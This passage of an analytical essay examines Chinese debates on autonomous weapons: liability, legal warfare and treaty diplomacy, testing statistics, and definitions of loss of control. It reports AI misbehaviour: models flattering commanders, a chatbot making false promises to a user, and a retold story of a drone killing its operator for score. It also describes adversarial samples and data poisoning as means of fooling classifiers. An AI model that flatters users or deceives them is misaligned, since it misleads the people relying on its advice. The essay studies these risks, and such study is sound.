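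The manufacturer is probably the least likely of all to be held liable. China's Product Quality Law leaves the quality supervision of military products to separate rules made by the government and the Central Military Commission. Foreign victims who sued would also face state immunity and classified designs, which Mako describes as obstacles to civil claims in general.

### Back to the ambulance

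The positions assign responsibility for the three deaths as follows.

| Position | Engineer | Unit that labelled the pictures | Commander | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Xie | Had a duty to take feasible precautions | Not treated separately | Primarily responsible, as the one who used the drone | Responsible for serious violations |
| Wu and Qiao | Shares responsibility | Shares responsibility | Shares responsibility | Not among the five groups |
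| *PLA Daily* on commanders | Not addressed | Not addressed | Bears it | Not addressed |
| Wang and Shi | Should answer for the design, but cannot fairly bear the disaster | Cannot fairly bear it | Cannot fairly bear it | Cannot fairly bear it |
| Criminal Law | Guilty if the classifier was substandard and the engineer knew or was negligent | Guilty if it broke weapon rules or neglected its duty | Guilty on the same conditions | Not covered |

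Whether a gap in responsibility remains depends on facts missing from the table. If the commander had read a warning that the classifier confused lorries with launchers, and sent the drone towards the town anyway, there is no gap. If the unit lied about its checks and everyone else reasonably believed it, most of the blame belongs to whoever signed the report. The engineers might still have to explain why they accepted a set of pictures that included almost no ambulances.

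If an autonomous weapon does harm even though everyone took proper care, nobody is guilty, but that alone is a weak objection to such weapons. A careful gunner isn't guilty either if a shell does harm because of an undetectable fault in its fuse, and few people would call that a responsibility gap.

The troubling case is one in which everyone took a small shortcut. The soldier labelled the pictures too quickly, the engineer skipped a test to meet the deadline, and the commander didn't ask how old the software was. Perhaps none of them broke a written rule, and no single shortcut would have destroyed the ambulance. A court could acquit all three even though their combined conduct was plainly reckless. State compensation would help the families but would not make any of the three behave differently next time.

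Wang and Shi's practical proposals would help more in this case than their theory does. They want a clear division of responsibilities, and systems whose decisions investigators can trace and audit. Records from such systems could help an investigator find out who labelled the lorries, who skipped the test and whether anyone objected. An army could also use the records to set the rule that was missing, such as a ban on using a classifier near a town until it has been tested on ambulances.

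## Legal warfare and China's position on autonomous weapons

Li and Xie, like Wu and Qiao, treat law as something that should restrain an army. The PLA also has a doctrine called legal warfare (法律战), in which law is a means of winning. This gives outsiders a reason to distrust China's statements on autonomous weapons. When Chinese diplomats talk about humanity and human control, they may be expressing a real concern or trying to restrict China's rivals.

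### Law as a means of winning

The CMC wrote legal warfare into the PLA's political work regulations in 2003, along with public opinion warfare and psychological warfare. Political officers are responsible for these "three warfares" (三战). They use the media to win support at home and abroad, try to weaken the enemy's will to fight, and use law to gain legitimacy, constrain opponents and support operations. An early edition of the Academy of Military Science's *Science of Military Strategy* similarly describes war as a political, economic, diplomatic and legal contest as well as a military one.

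Foreign definitions tend to be harsher. In a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), Thomas Christian Bächle and Xiran Liu describe legal warfare as a deliberate search for loopholes in regulations and international conventions to expand one's influence. This definition leaves out ways of using law to gain an advantage that need no loophole, such as when a government truthfully accuses its enemy of shelling a hospital.

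Legal warfare differs from the legal advice commanders ordinarily receive. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to have legal advisers available, and their job includes telling a commander when a strike would be unlawful. An adviser would ask whether the law permits a strike on the ammunition truck parked beside a block of flats. An officer engaged in legal warfare starts from the result the commander wants and asks how the law could help achieve it. He might publish photographs of the truck before the strike and accuse the enemy of using the residents as a shield. Both officers could correctly cite the same treaty article. Legal warfare probably works better for an army whose strikes are lawful.

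### The case for suspicion

The argument that China's humanitarian language is legal warfare combines three claims: that PLA doctrine treats law as a weapon, that the organisations that speak for China are bound by that doctrine, or at least by the Party leaders who approved it, and that China's position would restrict its rivals but not the PLA. If all three are true, it would be naive to take the language at face value.

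The doctrine exists, but China is not the only country to think this way. The American air force lawyer Charles Dunlap popularised the English word "lawfare" in 2001 to describe the use of law as a substitute for military means. Countries also protect their options without such a doctrine. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, describes the United States, Russia and Israel opposing a timetable for a binding agreement. Washington largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls. Britain did not join 50 other states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate. Ordinary self-interest is enough to explain Britain's reluctance, and it could explain China's too. The doctrine makes it more likely that some PLA officers see treaty talks as a form of combat, but it is not evidence about the purpose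 of any particular statement.

The claim about who is speaking is weaker. The political work regulations bind the PLA, but the foreign ministry mostly presents China's position at the UN. The Party leads both and could coordinate them, but that it does so would have to be shown. Chinese-language legal scholarship is especially hard to explain as a message to foreigners, because few of them will read it. Pan's defence of existing law and the 2024 article on humanitarian regulation are addressed to other Chinese lawyers. Li and Xie did write in English, but they called for a ban that goes well beyond the one China proposes. This makes the government's proposal look timid, which would serve a propaganda campaign poorly.

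(Chinese scholarship could still supply diplomats with arguments, of course. But this is true of law schools everywhere.)

China's five-trait ban is so narrow that it would restrict neither the PLA nor the American armed forces. The claim that China's position binds its rivals and spares the PLA is therefore only half right. To use the treaty to disarm the United States, China would have to propose banning something that the United States has or wants.

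China's more general language about human control could put more pressure on American officials than on PLA officers, who face much less outside questioning. Journalists, members of Congress and engineers at technology companies can all cite the principle when they question American officials. But Western campaigners were making the same demands long before Jiang Bin did, so China's language probably adds little pressure.

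Even if China adopted a rule purely for advantage, the rule could bind it later. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering to export a laser designed to damage eyesight. That year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against blinding lasers, and China joined it in 1998. In 2016 China cited the protocol as a model for one on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were never central to the PLA's plans, so they were easy to give up. Still, the case shows that China will sometimes accept a ban on a weapon that one of its companies is selling. Whether China signs matters more than why, and so far it hasn't signed any treaty on autonomous weapons.

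### Waiting until "conditions are ripe"

A less sinister explanation is strategic ambiguity, which Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find in the Chinese discussion as a whole. In treaty talks, this would mean that China supports a treaty clearly enough to get credit for it, but too vaguely to be held to it. Elsa Kania applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2018. The Chinese delegation had just told the UN expert group that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Kania pointed out that on the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

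China has since been vague about timing as well. In his Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako quotes a 2024 statement in which China supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". China used almost the same words at the UN in October 2025. The conditions are that countries first agree on how to define an autonomous weapon and which weapons a treaty would cover.

It is reasonable to want to define what a treaty would cover before negotiating it. But the expert group works by consensus, so China can keep the conditions for negotiation from being met simply by not agreeing to anyone else's definition. China's own definition is among the main things that divide the group, according to Mako, and other states seem unlikely to accept it.

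Many other governments thought the talks had advanced far enough to begin negotiations. Since 2024, the Dutch chair of the expert group had been revising a draft of possible treaty elements, known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A month later, China said that conditions still had to mature, so it was setting a higher standard than those 42 countries.

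Soon afterwards, on 6 November 2025, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on resolution L.41. The resolution called on the expert group to complete the elements of an instrument before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. According to Mako, 156 states voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained.

China's abstention on this resolution is hard to explain as legal warfare. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament aren't binding, so a yes vote would not have restricted the PLA. It would also have given China an easy diplomatic win by placing it alongside 156 countries against the United States. The abstention makes much more sense if China wanted to avoid both endorsing a timetable and being blamed for blocking one.

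Ellis thinks the ambiguity lets China display commitment to regulation abroad while staying free to govern these weapons on its own terms at home. Yet she analyses the international and domestic documents under nearly the same headings, including human control, harm to humanity and double standards. Only her analysis of the international documents has a heading for disputes over definitions. China therefore seems to raise many of the same concerns with both audiences, and the ambiguity may lie mainly in the definitions, which determine what a treaty would forbid.

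### Performing responsibility

Bächle and Liu argue that China "performs" responsibility, meaning that it talks about the dangers of military AI partly to be seen as a responsible power. They read roughly 50 articles on military AI that Chinese state media published between 2017 and 2024. The articles consistently declined to endorse autonomous weapons, and they became more cautious over time. In November 2018, *PLA Daily* said that excessive worry could hold back the development of AI. By 2023 the newspaper was warning about weapons that malfunction and retelling a story from a British conference about an AI-controlled drone that killed its operator to get a higher score.

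This caution depends on which country has the weapons, which is the best evidence that it is partly for show. At least a third of the 2023 and 2024 articles on People's Daily Online dealt with American military AI, often very critically. But when South Africa opened a defence AI centre, the news outlet *China Military* was mildly encouraging and mentioned no risks. Bächle and Liu admit that a single article about South Africa is only an anecdote. In another article, *China Military* complained that the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons didn't prohibit the development of any particular system, although the ban that China suggested in 2018 didn't either.

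Bächle and Liu's finding that state media avoid promoting Chinese military AI is less secure, because it depends on their search terms. They searched People's Daily Online for terms taken from UN and Red Cross documents, such as "military AI" and "autonomous weapon", and found fewer than 20 articles a year. PLA writers usually prefer "intelligentized" or "unmanned", and Lim's broader search of *PLA Daily* found far more articles. Bächle and Liu also note that coverage of the 2019 National Day parade called the drones "unmanned" and never mentioned artificial intelligence. They see this as part of an effort to look responsible, but the reporters may have been using the normal word.

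They warn that Chinese boasts about weapons can be misread because 自主 means both "autonomous" and "independent". State media often praise China for 自主研发武器, developing weapons without foreign help. In a different order, 研发自主武器, the same words mean developing autonomous weapons. A careless translation could therefore make a remark about self-reliance look like an admission that China is developing autonomous weapons.

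Bächle and Liu also suggest that the contradiction between China's cautious language and its military investment may be a kind of psychological warfare, because uncertainty about what an enemy can do is frightening. This is possible, but it makes the theory almost impossible to test. If caution, showing off weapons, and doing both at once all count as warfare, nothing China does could be evidence against the theory.

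### Signatures refused

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain offer a better test, because China had to decide whether to endorse a text. The summits are held outside the UN, and their documents are not legally binding. China endorsed the first document, a general call to action, in The Hague in 2023. According to Reuters reports cited by Ellis, China then opted out of the "blueprint" that about sixty countries endorsed in Seoul in September 2024, and both China and the United States opted out of a joint declaration at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain.

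| Occasion | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | Endorsed the call to action | Endorsed it |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Declined to endorse the blueprint | Endorsed it |
| UN First Committee, L.41, November 2025 | Abstained | Voted against |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Declined to endorse the declaration | Declined |
| CCW review conference, November 2026 | Expressed support or willingness for a new protocol | Reluctant to accept binding rules |

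If China mainly wanted to look responsible, signing the voluntary Seoul blueprint was an excellent opportunity. Instead, its refusal put it in the headlines as the country that opted out, while the United States got the credit for signing. Xinhua nevertheless presented the summit to Chinese readers as a sign of China's commitment to AI safety, citing a Chinese representative's call to work together against the risks. Bächle and Liu use this report as an example of performing responsibility, but they leave out China's refusal. The refusal suggests that the performance was mainly for a domestic audience.

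China may have objected to the text, to the precedent, or to the organisers. The Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, started the summits, while China has consistently treated the CCW as the proper forum for autonomous weapons. Mako says China prefers the CCW because the major powers belong to it, but each of them also has a veto there. China would have refused whether it favoured the UN on principle or wanted to keep its veto, so its refusals at the summits don't show which matters more to Beijing.

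### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. China now had a chance to show whether it thought conditions were ripe for negotiations.

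Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again relying on the *Guardian*, lists China among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. The phrase could describe a government that wants negotiations immediately or one that would merely not walk out of them, though it sounds more favourable than the previous year's abstention. According to the same account, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, a month after both had joined the call for a strict negotiating mandate.

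China never had to say which kind of support it meant, because Russia was blocking the talks. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included a promise to "negotiate" prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and doesn't mention China.

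According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the countries agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. This result suits China: it has two more years without new restrictions, any agreement will still need its consent, and other governments got the blame. But the outcome is poor evidence of whether China wanted the talks to fail, since a country that sincerely supported a protocol would have ended up in the same position.

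Some Chinese experts would prefer that fewer countries negotiate the rules. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued at Tsinghua University in mid-2026 that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. Bot Mutiny reports that during the week of the Geneva conference, American officials said Xi and President Trump had talked about the need for human control over autonomous weapons. An agreement between the two countries would at least remove Russia's veto. It would also make it harder for China to stay vague, because the United States, as the only other party, would presumably want to know which of the PLA's drones the agreement covered.

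## Whether military AI can be trusted and tested

Chinese defence engineers worry first that military AI will fail the army that uses it. A missile that steers towards a decoy misses the real target, and a program that mistakes friendly tanks for enemy ones may kill crews on its own side. An army would want to prevent both failures even if it did not care about the law.

These engineers want AI to be 可信, the Chinese word for "trustworthy". Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should be a trustworthy tool for humanity, and a Xinhua commentary on the PLA's website explained the word as safe, reliable and controllable. That definition covers AI in general, and engineers use more specific terms. A drone that hunts tanks is *reliable* if it finds them as consistently on its hundredth flight as on its first. It is *robust* if it still finds them through smoke or when the enemy is trying to fool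 it. It is *explainable* if people can learn why it labelled something a tank, which might be because of the gun barrel or only because of the mud around the tracks. It is *controllable* if people can direct it and stop it.

Trustworthiness and ethics are separate subjects, though they overlap. An operator could still commit a war crime with a drone that has all four properties, by sending it to attack a village. A mine-clearing robot that keeps getting stuck in ditches is untrustworthy but raises no ethical problem. The two subjects overlap when a machine picks the wrong target, as with the ambulance that a badly trained drone mistook for a rocket launcher. An engineer and a lawyer would both want to prevent that strike, but the engineer would also object if the drone had hit a rock by mistake.

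### Complaints from inside the defence industry

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study of Chinese journal articles, describes the problems Chinese specialists see with military AI. Sam Bresnick read 130 articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and looked most closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its universities wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. Like the legal scholars, these writers were addressing Chinese colleagues, not foreigners.

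Their complaints about data are the most specific to China. The country has not fought a war in over four decades, so the PLA has little combat data for training weapons. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data is on paper and that units seldom digitise it. Exercises also produce data, but they lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even a war might help less than expected, because somebody has to label what the sensors record, such as whose vehicle is burning in a picture, and that is hard in the confusion of battle against an enemy who practises deception.

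Some authors want to make more use of the data the PLA already has. Transfer learning, for example, adapts a model trained on one task, such as recognising cargo ships, to a similar task with fewer examples. Others propose simulating the missing data, combining small datasets with human knowledge in a form that machines can process, or bringing in commercial data companies. Simulation is expensive, and a simulated enemy behaves only in ways the programmers thought of.

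Bresnick's table of typical concerns has eight entries on explainability, three on reliability, and two each on robustness and controllability. The entries are examples, not a count of articles. Some authors feared that officers wouldn't trust recommendations they couldn't understand. Others feared automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes. Both fears have the same cause, which is that an officer who can't see the reasons for advice can't tell good advice from bad, and so tends to accept all of it or none of it.

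Jamming makes the problem worse because it can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Some authors therefore recommend giving the drone more autonomy. But the drone would then be making its own decisions while the enemy was interfering with it, which is when its designers have the least reason to trust it.

Bresnick's evidence has limits, some of which he points out himself. He selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and the other 71 evidently didn't, so the study cannot show that most Chinese specialists are worried. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. That is sensible, but an engineer may recommend better sensors only because sensors are their field. Bresnick's search paired AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". Articles about strategic stability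 nearly always mention something that threatens it, so it is less surprising that most of the writers he studied were concerned about stability.

Some of the articles' claims have also held up better than others. Several authors wrote that AI could not handle abstract concepts or reason for itself, which was a fair description in 2021 but no longer is. A better model does not solve the lack of combat data, the use of paper records or the absence of test standards.

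### How a small change can fool a classifier

One entry in the table concerns adversarial samples, inputs that someone has designed to make a model err. Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Let *x* be a photograph, which a computer stores as a long list of pixel values, and let *f*(*x*) be the label that the classifier gives it. An adversarial sample adds a small change *d* such that

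*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), while the size of *d* stays below a fixed bound.

Without the bound, the definition would include disguising a tank as a bus, which would fool people too. If the bound is low enough, a person sees the same tank in both photographs, but the classifier labels the second one a bus.

Such a small change can matter because the classifier adds up evidence from the whole picture. Suppose a photograph has a million pixels, and a slight change to any one of them moves the classifier's score by a hundred-thousandth of a point. Changing every pixel moves the score by ten points if all the changes push it in the same direction. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about a hundredth of a point. A classifier can therefore work well in dust and bad light and still fail against someone who has studied it. Ordinary testing mostly involves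 dust and bad light, so it may never reveal the weakness.

On a battlefield, an attacker has to alter the object itself rather than a digital file, and the alteration has to work from different angles and distances. This is harder than in a laboratory, and older tricks may be cheaper. The writers Bresnick studied also worried about those, including camouflage and decoys that imitate the heat or appearance of a real target. Another of their concerns was data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from and so makes it faulty from the start, whereas an adversarial sample causes errors in a finished model.

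PLA-affiliated researchers have good reason to study all of this. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei argued in PLA Daily in 2020 that reliability depends on more than design, because armies at war routinely break into and sabotage each other's systems. An airliner's software has to cope with storms, but military software also has to cope with an enemy looking for its weak points. Taiwanese writers are openly discussing how to exploit such weaknesses. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* ("On the transformation of Chinese Communist wargaming"), an article for Taiwan's navy journal, Chang Chih-wei (2026) recommends polluting the data and using tactical deception to defeat the AI systems that the PLA uses in its war games.

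Research on how classifiers fail can help China repair its own classifiers or fool American ones, and readers can seldom tell from a journal article's title which use its author had in mind. Some Chinese authors explained that hypersonic missiles confuse American sensors by reflecting less radar, flying flatter paths and giving off less heat, and then worried that an enemy could deceive Chinese sensors in similar ways.

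The writers Bresnick cites proposed defences including networks that keep working after losing a node, software that searches for vulnerabilities, and "zero trust" security, under which a network checks every user and device each time they seek access. These would help against hackers and poisoned files, but not against a patterned tarpaulin on a lorry, because the drone's own camera captures the pattern.

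### What 300 clean trials prove

A drone that misidentifies an average of one vehicle in a hundred could still identify all 300 vehicles in a test correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent.

Statisticians can calculate how high the failure rate *p* could be before *n* trials without a failure had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. They solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small *p* the answer is close to 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and for 300 trials it is about 1 percent.

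The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. If the drones check 5,000 vehicles during a campaign, a rate of 1 percent means 50 mistakes. The engineers would need 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1 percent. One failure in the first 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the trials resemble the war and are independent of one another. If all 300 flights cover the same range and pass the same six vehicles in fine weather, they provide closer to a handful of independent trials than 300. Testing every combination of four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and day and night would take 24 sets of trials, or 7,200 flights at 300 per set. These trials would still leave out smoke, snow on a camouflage net, and any vehicle the enemy hasn't yet shown.

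Suppose a drone fails only 1 percent of the time in the conditions that engineers tested, but a fifth of the cases it meets in war are unlike anything in the tests, and it fails in 20 percent of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1 percent + 0.2 × 20 percent, or 4.8 percent, nearly five times the rate in the test report. The share of unfamiliar cases would also soon grow, because once the enemy noticed that the drone couldn't recognise vehicles under wet netting, it would cover more of them that way.

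The Chinese writers Bresnick surveyed also argued that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, so nobody can evaluate it fully. They added that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China lacked standards for conducting them. Some recommended dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment, better simulation, and standard datasets for comparing AI-enabled missiles.

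A standard dataset would at least stop each manufacturer from choosing its own test data, but manufacturers could then train their missiles to pass that particular test. Lim found that writers in *PLA Daily* have warned of a similar problem, a "high score, low ability" trap in which a system trained on narrow data does well in evaluation and badly in the field. The phrase is a familiar complaint about Chinese students who excel at exams. As with exams, the remedy is probably to keep the test data secret and change it often.

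Some authors also want whole systems tested, not just single machines. If each drone in a swarm of 50 has an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a mission, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will fail. A swarm can probably withstand the loss of one drone. But 50 drones with the same software may all make the same mistake about the same vehicle, and testing one drone at a time wouldn't show what happens when all of them attack it.

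Engineers can't test a weapon in exactly the conditions of the coming war, which is also the best argument for explainability. If they could, they would only need to measure how often it failed, not understand how it worked. Knowing what the weapon relies on helps them judge how it will perform in conditions they haven't tested. A classifier that recognises tanks by the barrel will probably still recognise them in snow, while one that relies on mud may not, even if both had perfect scores in summer trials.

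### Does the PLA overrate AI?

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, looked at whether the PLA was ignoring AI's problems or betting on AI in spite of them. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI, and 40 discussed how AI could help with military decisions.

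Takagi found the same objections as Bresnick, and some about language models, which were then new. A model like ChatGPT needs a huge amount of good training data, but reconnaissance data and intercepted radio messages arrive without labels, and the enemy has planted some of the information in them. Some writers argued that the model merely predicts the next word, so its answers would be random on military subjects missing from its training data. That was too pessimistic even for the models of 2023, and newer models can also look up documents that weren't in their training data, though this doesn't help if the enemy wrote the documents.

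In an April article on combining crewed and uncrewed units, PLA Daily (2023) described unmanned vehicles as low in autonomy, fairly weak in performance and not yet suited to a fast, hard-fought battlefield.

Many writers were still enthusiastic, and Takagi reports several of their arguments. One is that quantity can turn into quality, meaning that with enough data and a large enough model, AI acquires abilities that nobody built into it, as ChatGPT seemed to. Later progress has tended to support this argument. It is a reason to expect more capable models, but a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to deceive.

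Another argument is that military AI could learn to fight future wars without learning from past ones, just as AlphaZero taught itself Go by playing against itself and then beat AlphaGo, which had studied human games. But a computer can play millions of perfectly realistic games of Go because the game has a few fixed rules, and nobody has such rules for war. A program that practised against itself in a war simulator would become very good at the simulator but not necessarily at war, which is the same "high score, low ability" problem.

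In the most ambitious argument, one writer suggested that many problems of conventional warfare may lose their meaning once AI produces a new form of war. The writer compared them to the manure from early twentieth-century London's 300,000 horses, which was a serious problem until motor cars replaced the horses. Some problems of conventional warfare may disappear this way, but the argument doesn't cover poisoned data and fragile classifiers, because these arrived with AI, as traffic jams and exhaust fumes arrived with the car.

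Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's dangers and limits, and of the risk that its reforms rest on an overestimate of AI. The newspaper did print objections, but many people wrote those 370 articles, and those who warned about unlabelled data may not be those who predicted that AI would dominate decisions in battle. Takagi counts the articles on each use of AI but gives no comparable count for its limits, so his figures don't show how common the doubts were.

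Three years earlier, Xu and Yang had offered a less flattering explanation in PLA Daily: a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. They wrote that AI was not yet strong enough for anyone to guarantee it would be robust and predictable, but that countries would go ahead anyway because no great power dares to fall behind. If they are right, more awareness of the risks wouldn't slow countries down much.

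*PLA Daily* has since given more attention to these problems. Lim counted nine articles that linked AI to training data, data quality or similar subjects in 2018, 77 in 2025, and 71 in the first half of 2026. Their share of the paper's AI articles rose from about 0.9 percent in 2018 to about 3.1 percent in 2025. This shift is much bigger than the one in reassurances about the commander's final authority, and growing coverage of AI explains far less of it. Part of the subject's appeal may be that engineers can make progress on bad data.

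Enthusiasm for military AI persists. On 3 November 2026, PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* ("A brief analysis of how AI empowers operations") described the study of how AI strengthens operations as the key to gaining an advantage in combat. Two days later, another PLA Daily article argued that AI had made the battlefield more transparent but had hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it from command. A staff officer with a paper map might write "unconfirmed" beside a sighting, while on a screen the same sighting may appear as a red symbol that looks as certain as all the others.

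Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu, of the PLA National Defense University's Joint Operations College, gave a more specific warning in PLA Daily in October 2026. Most of their article is an admiring survey of foreign command systems, including Ukrainian software that drafts several plans for a brigade and leaves its commander to choose the target and timing. They also discuss programs that judge within minutes whether a strike has destroyed its target, which used to require reconnaissance and people studying photographs. As algorithms make more of these judgements, they wrote, the harm from a misjudgement grows with the algorithms' speed. If a program wrongly reports that an air-defence battery has been destroyed, the next wave of aircraft may be on its way before anyone has checked the photographs.

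Li and Ji want human review and a traceable chain of responsibility to develop alongside programs that assess strike damage. But review takes time, and the programs are attractive mainly because they save time. Li and Ji don't say how much of the time saved they would give up. A practical compromise might be to have a person check the judgments on which lives depend, such as whether a battery is out of action, and let the program decide alone whether an empty warehouse needs a second missile.

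### An adviser that agrees with the commander

Human review is less useful if the mistake began with the human. On 9 June 2026, the *PLA Daily* warned about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly false. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the article called this far more dangerous in military use than in daily life. A model that feeds a commander's prejudices can enclose him in an "information cocoon". The article predicted that this would lead to more tactical and strategic miscalculations, and so to more losses and collateral damage.

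The cause is how companies train the models. The day before, *如何避免AI大模型“顺着你说”？* ("How to stop AI models 'going along with what you say'", 2026), from the state broadcaster's CCTV News, had explained this to the public. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. But people also give high ratings to answers that make them feel good, so the model learns to agree with them. The report gave the example of a man from Hebei who lost 600 yuan after following a chatbot's advice on changing a flight. When he complained, the chatbot promised to compensate him, asked for his payment code, and eventually drafted a lawsuit against itself for him.

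Tian Tian, who works on AI safety, told the broadcaster that models rarely get clear factual questions wrong, such as whether the sun or the moon is closer to the earth, but are more likely to follow the user's preferences when a question is ambiguous. This is a problem for command posts, because an officer can look up a missile's range, but a question such as whether the enemy will defend the northern beach has no clear answer.

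Sycophancy also bypasses the safeguard on which *PLA Daily* usually relies, that the commander makes the final decision. That safeguard works when the commander notices the model's errors. But if he favours a northern beach and asks the model to confirm that it is the best place to land, the model may produce a well-written case for it. He then makes the final decision with more confidence but no more information, and staff who might have objected have to argue against the model's answer as well as his own view.

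The *PLA Daily* article called for action to keep sycophancy from harming PLA operations, but Liu reports this call only in general terms. Civilians offered more specific remedies. The experts on CCTV News advised people to ask neutral questions, supply evidence with them, and check the reply against other sources before making a decision. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thought that better technique could reduce sycophancy but not eliminate it as long as training depends on human ratings. In the Netherlands, where the army is developing its own chatbot for wartime use, the researcher Jonathan Kwik proposed in 2025 combining better design with better user training, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*.

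A command staff could adopt the civilian advice fairly easily. It could forbid officers to tell the model which plan the commander prefers, ask one model for the case for a plan and another for the case against, and have a junior officer check the facts in both. Two models trained on the same data might share the same blind spots, but the commander would at least read an objection, though he might not welcome it. If the PLA trains its own models on officers' ratings, and officers give the highest ratings to answers that agree with the commander, the models will learn to agree with him.

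## What Chinese writers mean by loss of control

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, covers at least four problems. A naval gun may malfunction and fire into a harbour. A system may work well while its crew can no longer follow what it is doing or stop it. A machine may pursue its own aims against the people who built it. Knowledge of how to make nerve gas may spread to terrorists, even if the AI model that explained it did exactly what its user asked. PLA authors write about malfunctions much more often than about rebellious machines, which English-speaking readers may expect to be the main concern.

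### Li Qiang's definition

The most careful attempt to define 失控 (loss of control) is Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), an entry by Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote with Xie Dan in 2019. Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. Writers usually treat it as the opposite of control, so anything short of control counts as loss of control. To control something, people must be able to assess it clearly and accurately and correct it as it goes along.

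Li proposes that an AI system is out of control if it does not follow the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

The "or" makes this very broad, so it covers weapons that work as intended as well as weapons that make mistakes. A drone that mistakes a harvester for a gun counts as out of control because it isn't doing what people intended, even if its operator is watching and can call it off. An AI-guided torpedo with no link to its ship also counts as out of control every time a crew fires it, because nobody can intervene, even if it sinks the ship they chose.

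The American companion glossary from Brookings defines loss of control more narrowly, as a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. It lists misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. The drone that attacks the harvester wouldn't count as loss of control as long as its operator could call it off. If the two governments agreed to notify each other of loss-of-control incidents, and each used its own experts' definition, China would have many more to report.

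Li adds two special cases from other documents. One is "behavioural loss of control", in which an AI agent leaves its preset course, with unpredictable physical consequences. The cause may be a badly matched objective, a failure to manage resources, or drift as the agent evolves. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) attributes the phrase to a white paper that China Telecom released with Huawei, a Ministry of Public Security research institute and others.

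The other case is the spread of weapons knowledge, which Li takes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding civilian document of September 2025. AI models learn from text that includes the basic theory of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists could use a model to gather that knowledge and then design and make such weapons. This doesn't fit Li's definition well, because the model may be working as its makers intended and under full supervision. "Control" here is closer to its meaning in "arms control", and the failure is in the system for keeping the knowledge from people who would misuse it.

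One of the framework's remedies, quoted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), is to leave sensitive data about these weapons out of training. That is sensible for a public chatbot, but an army training a model to plan missile strikes would hardly remove everything about missiles.

### Two tests from the law on armed groups

Li also offers two legal tests of control "for reference". The entry doesn't name the cases they come from, but both are famous.

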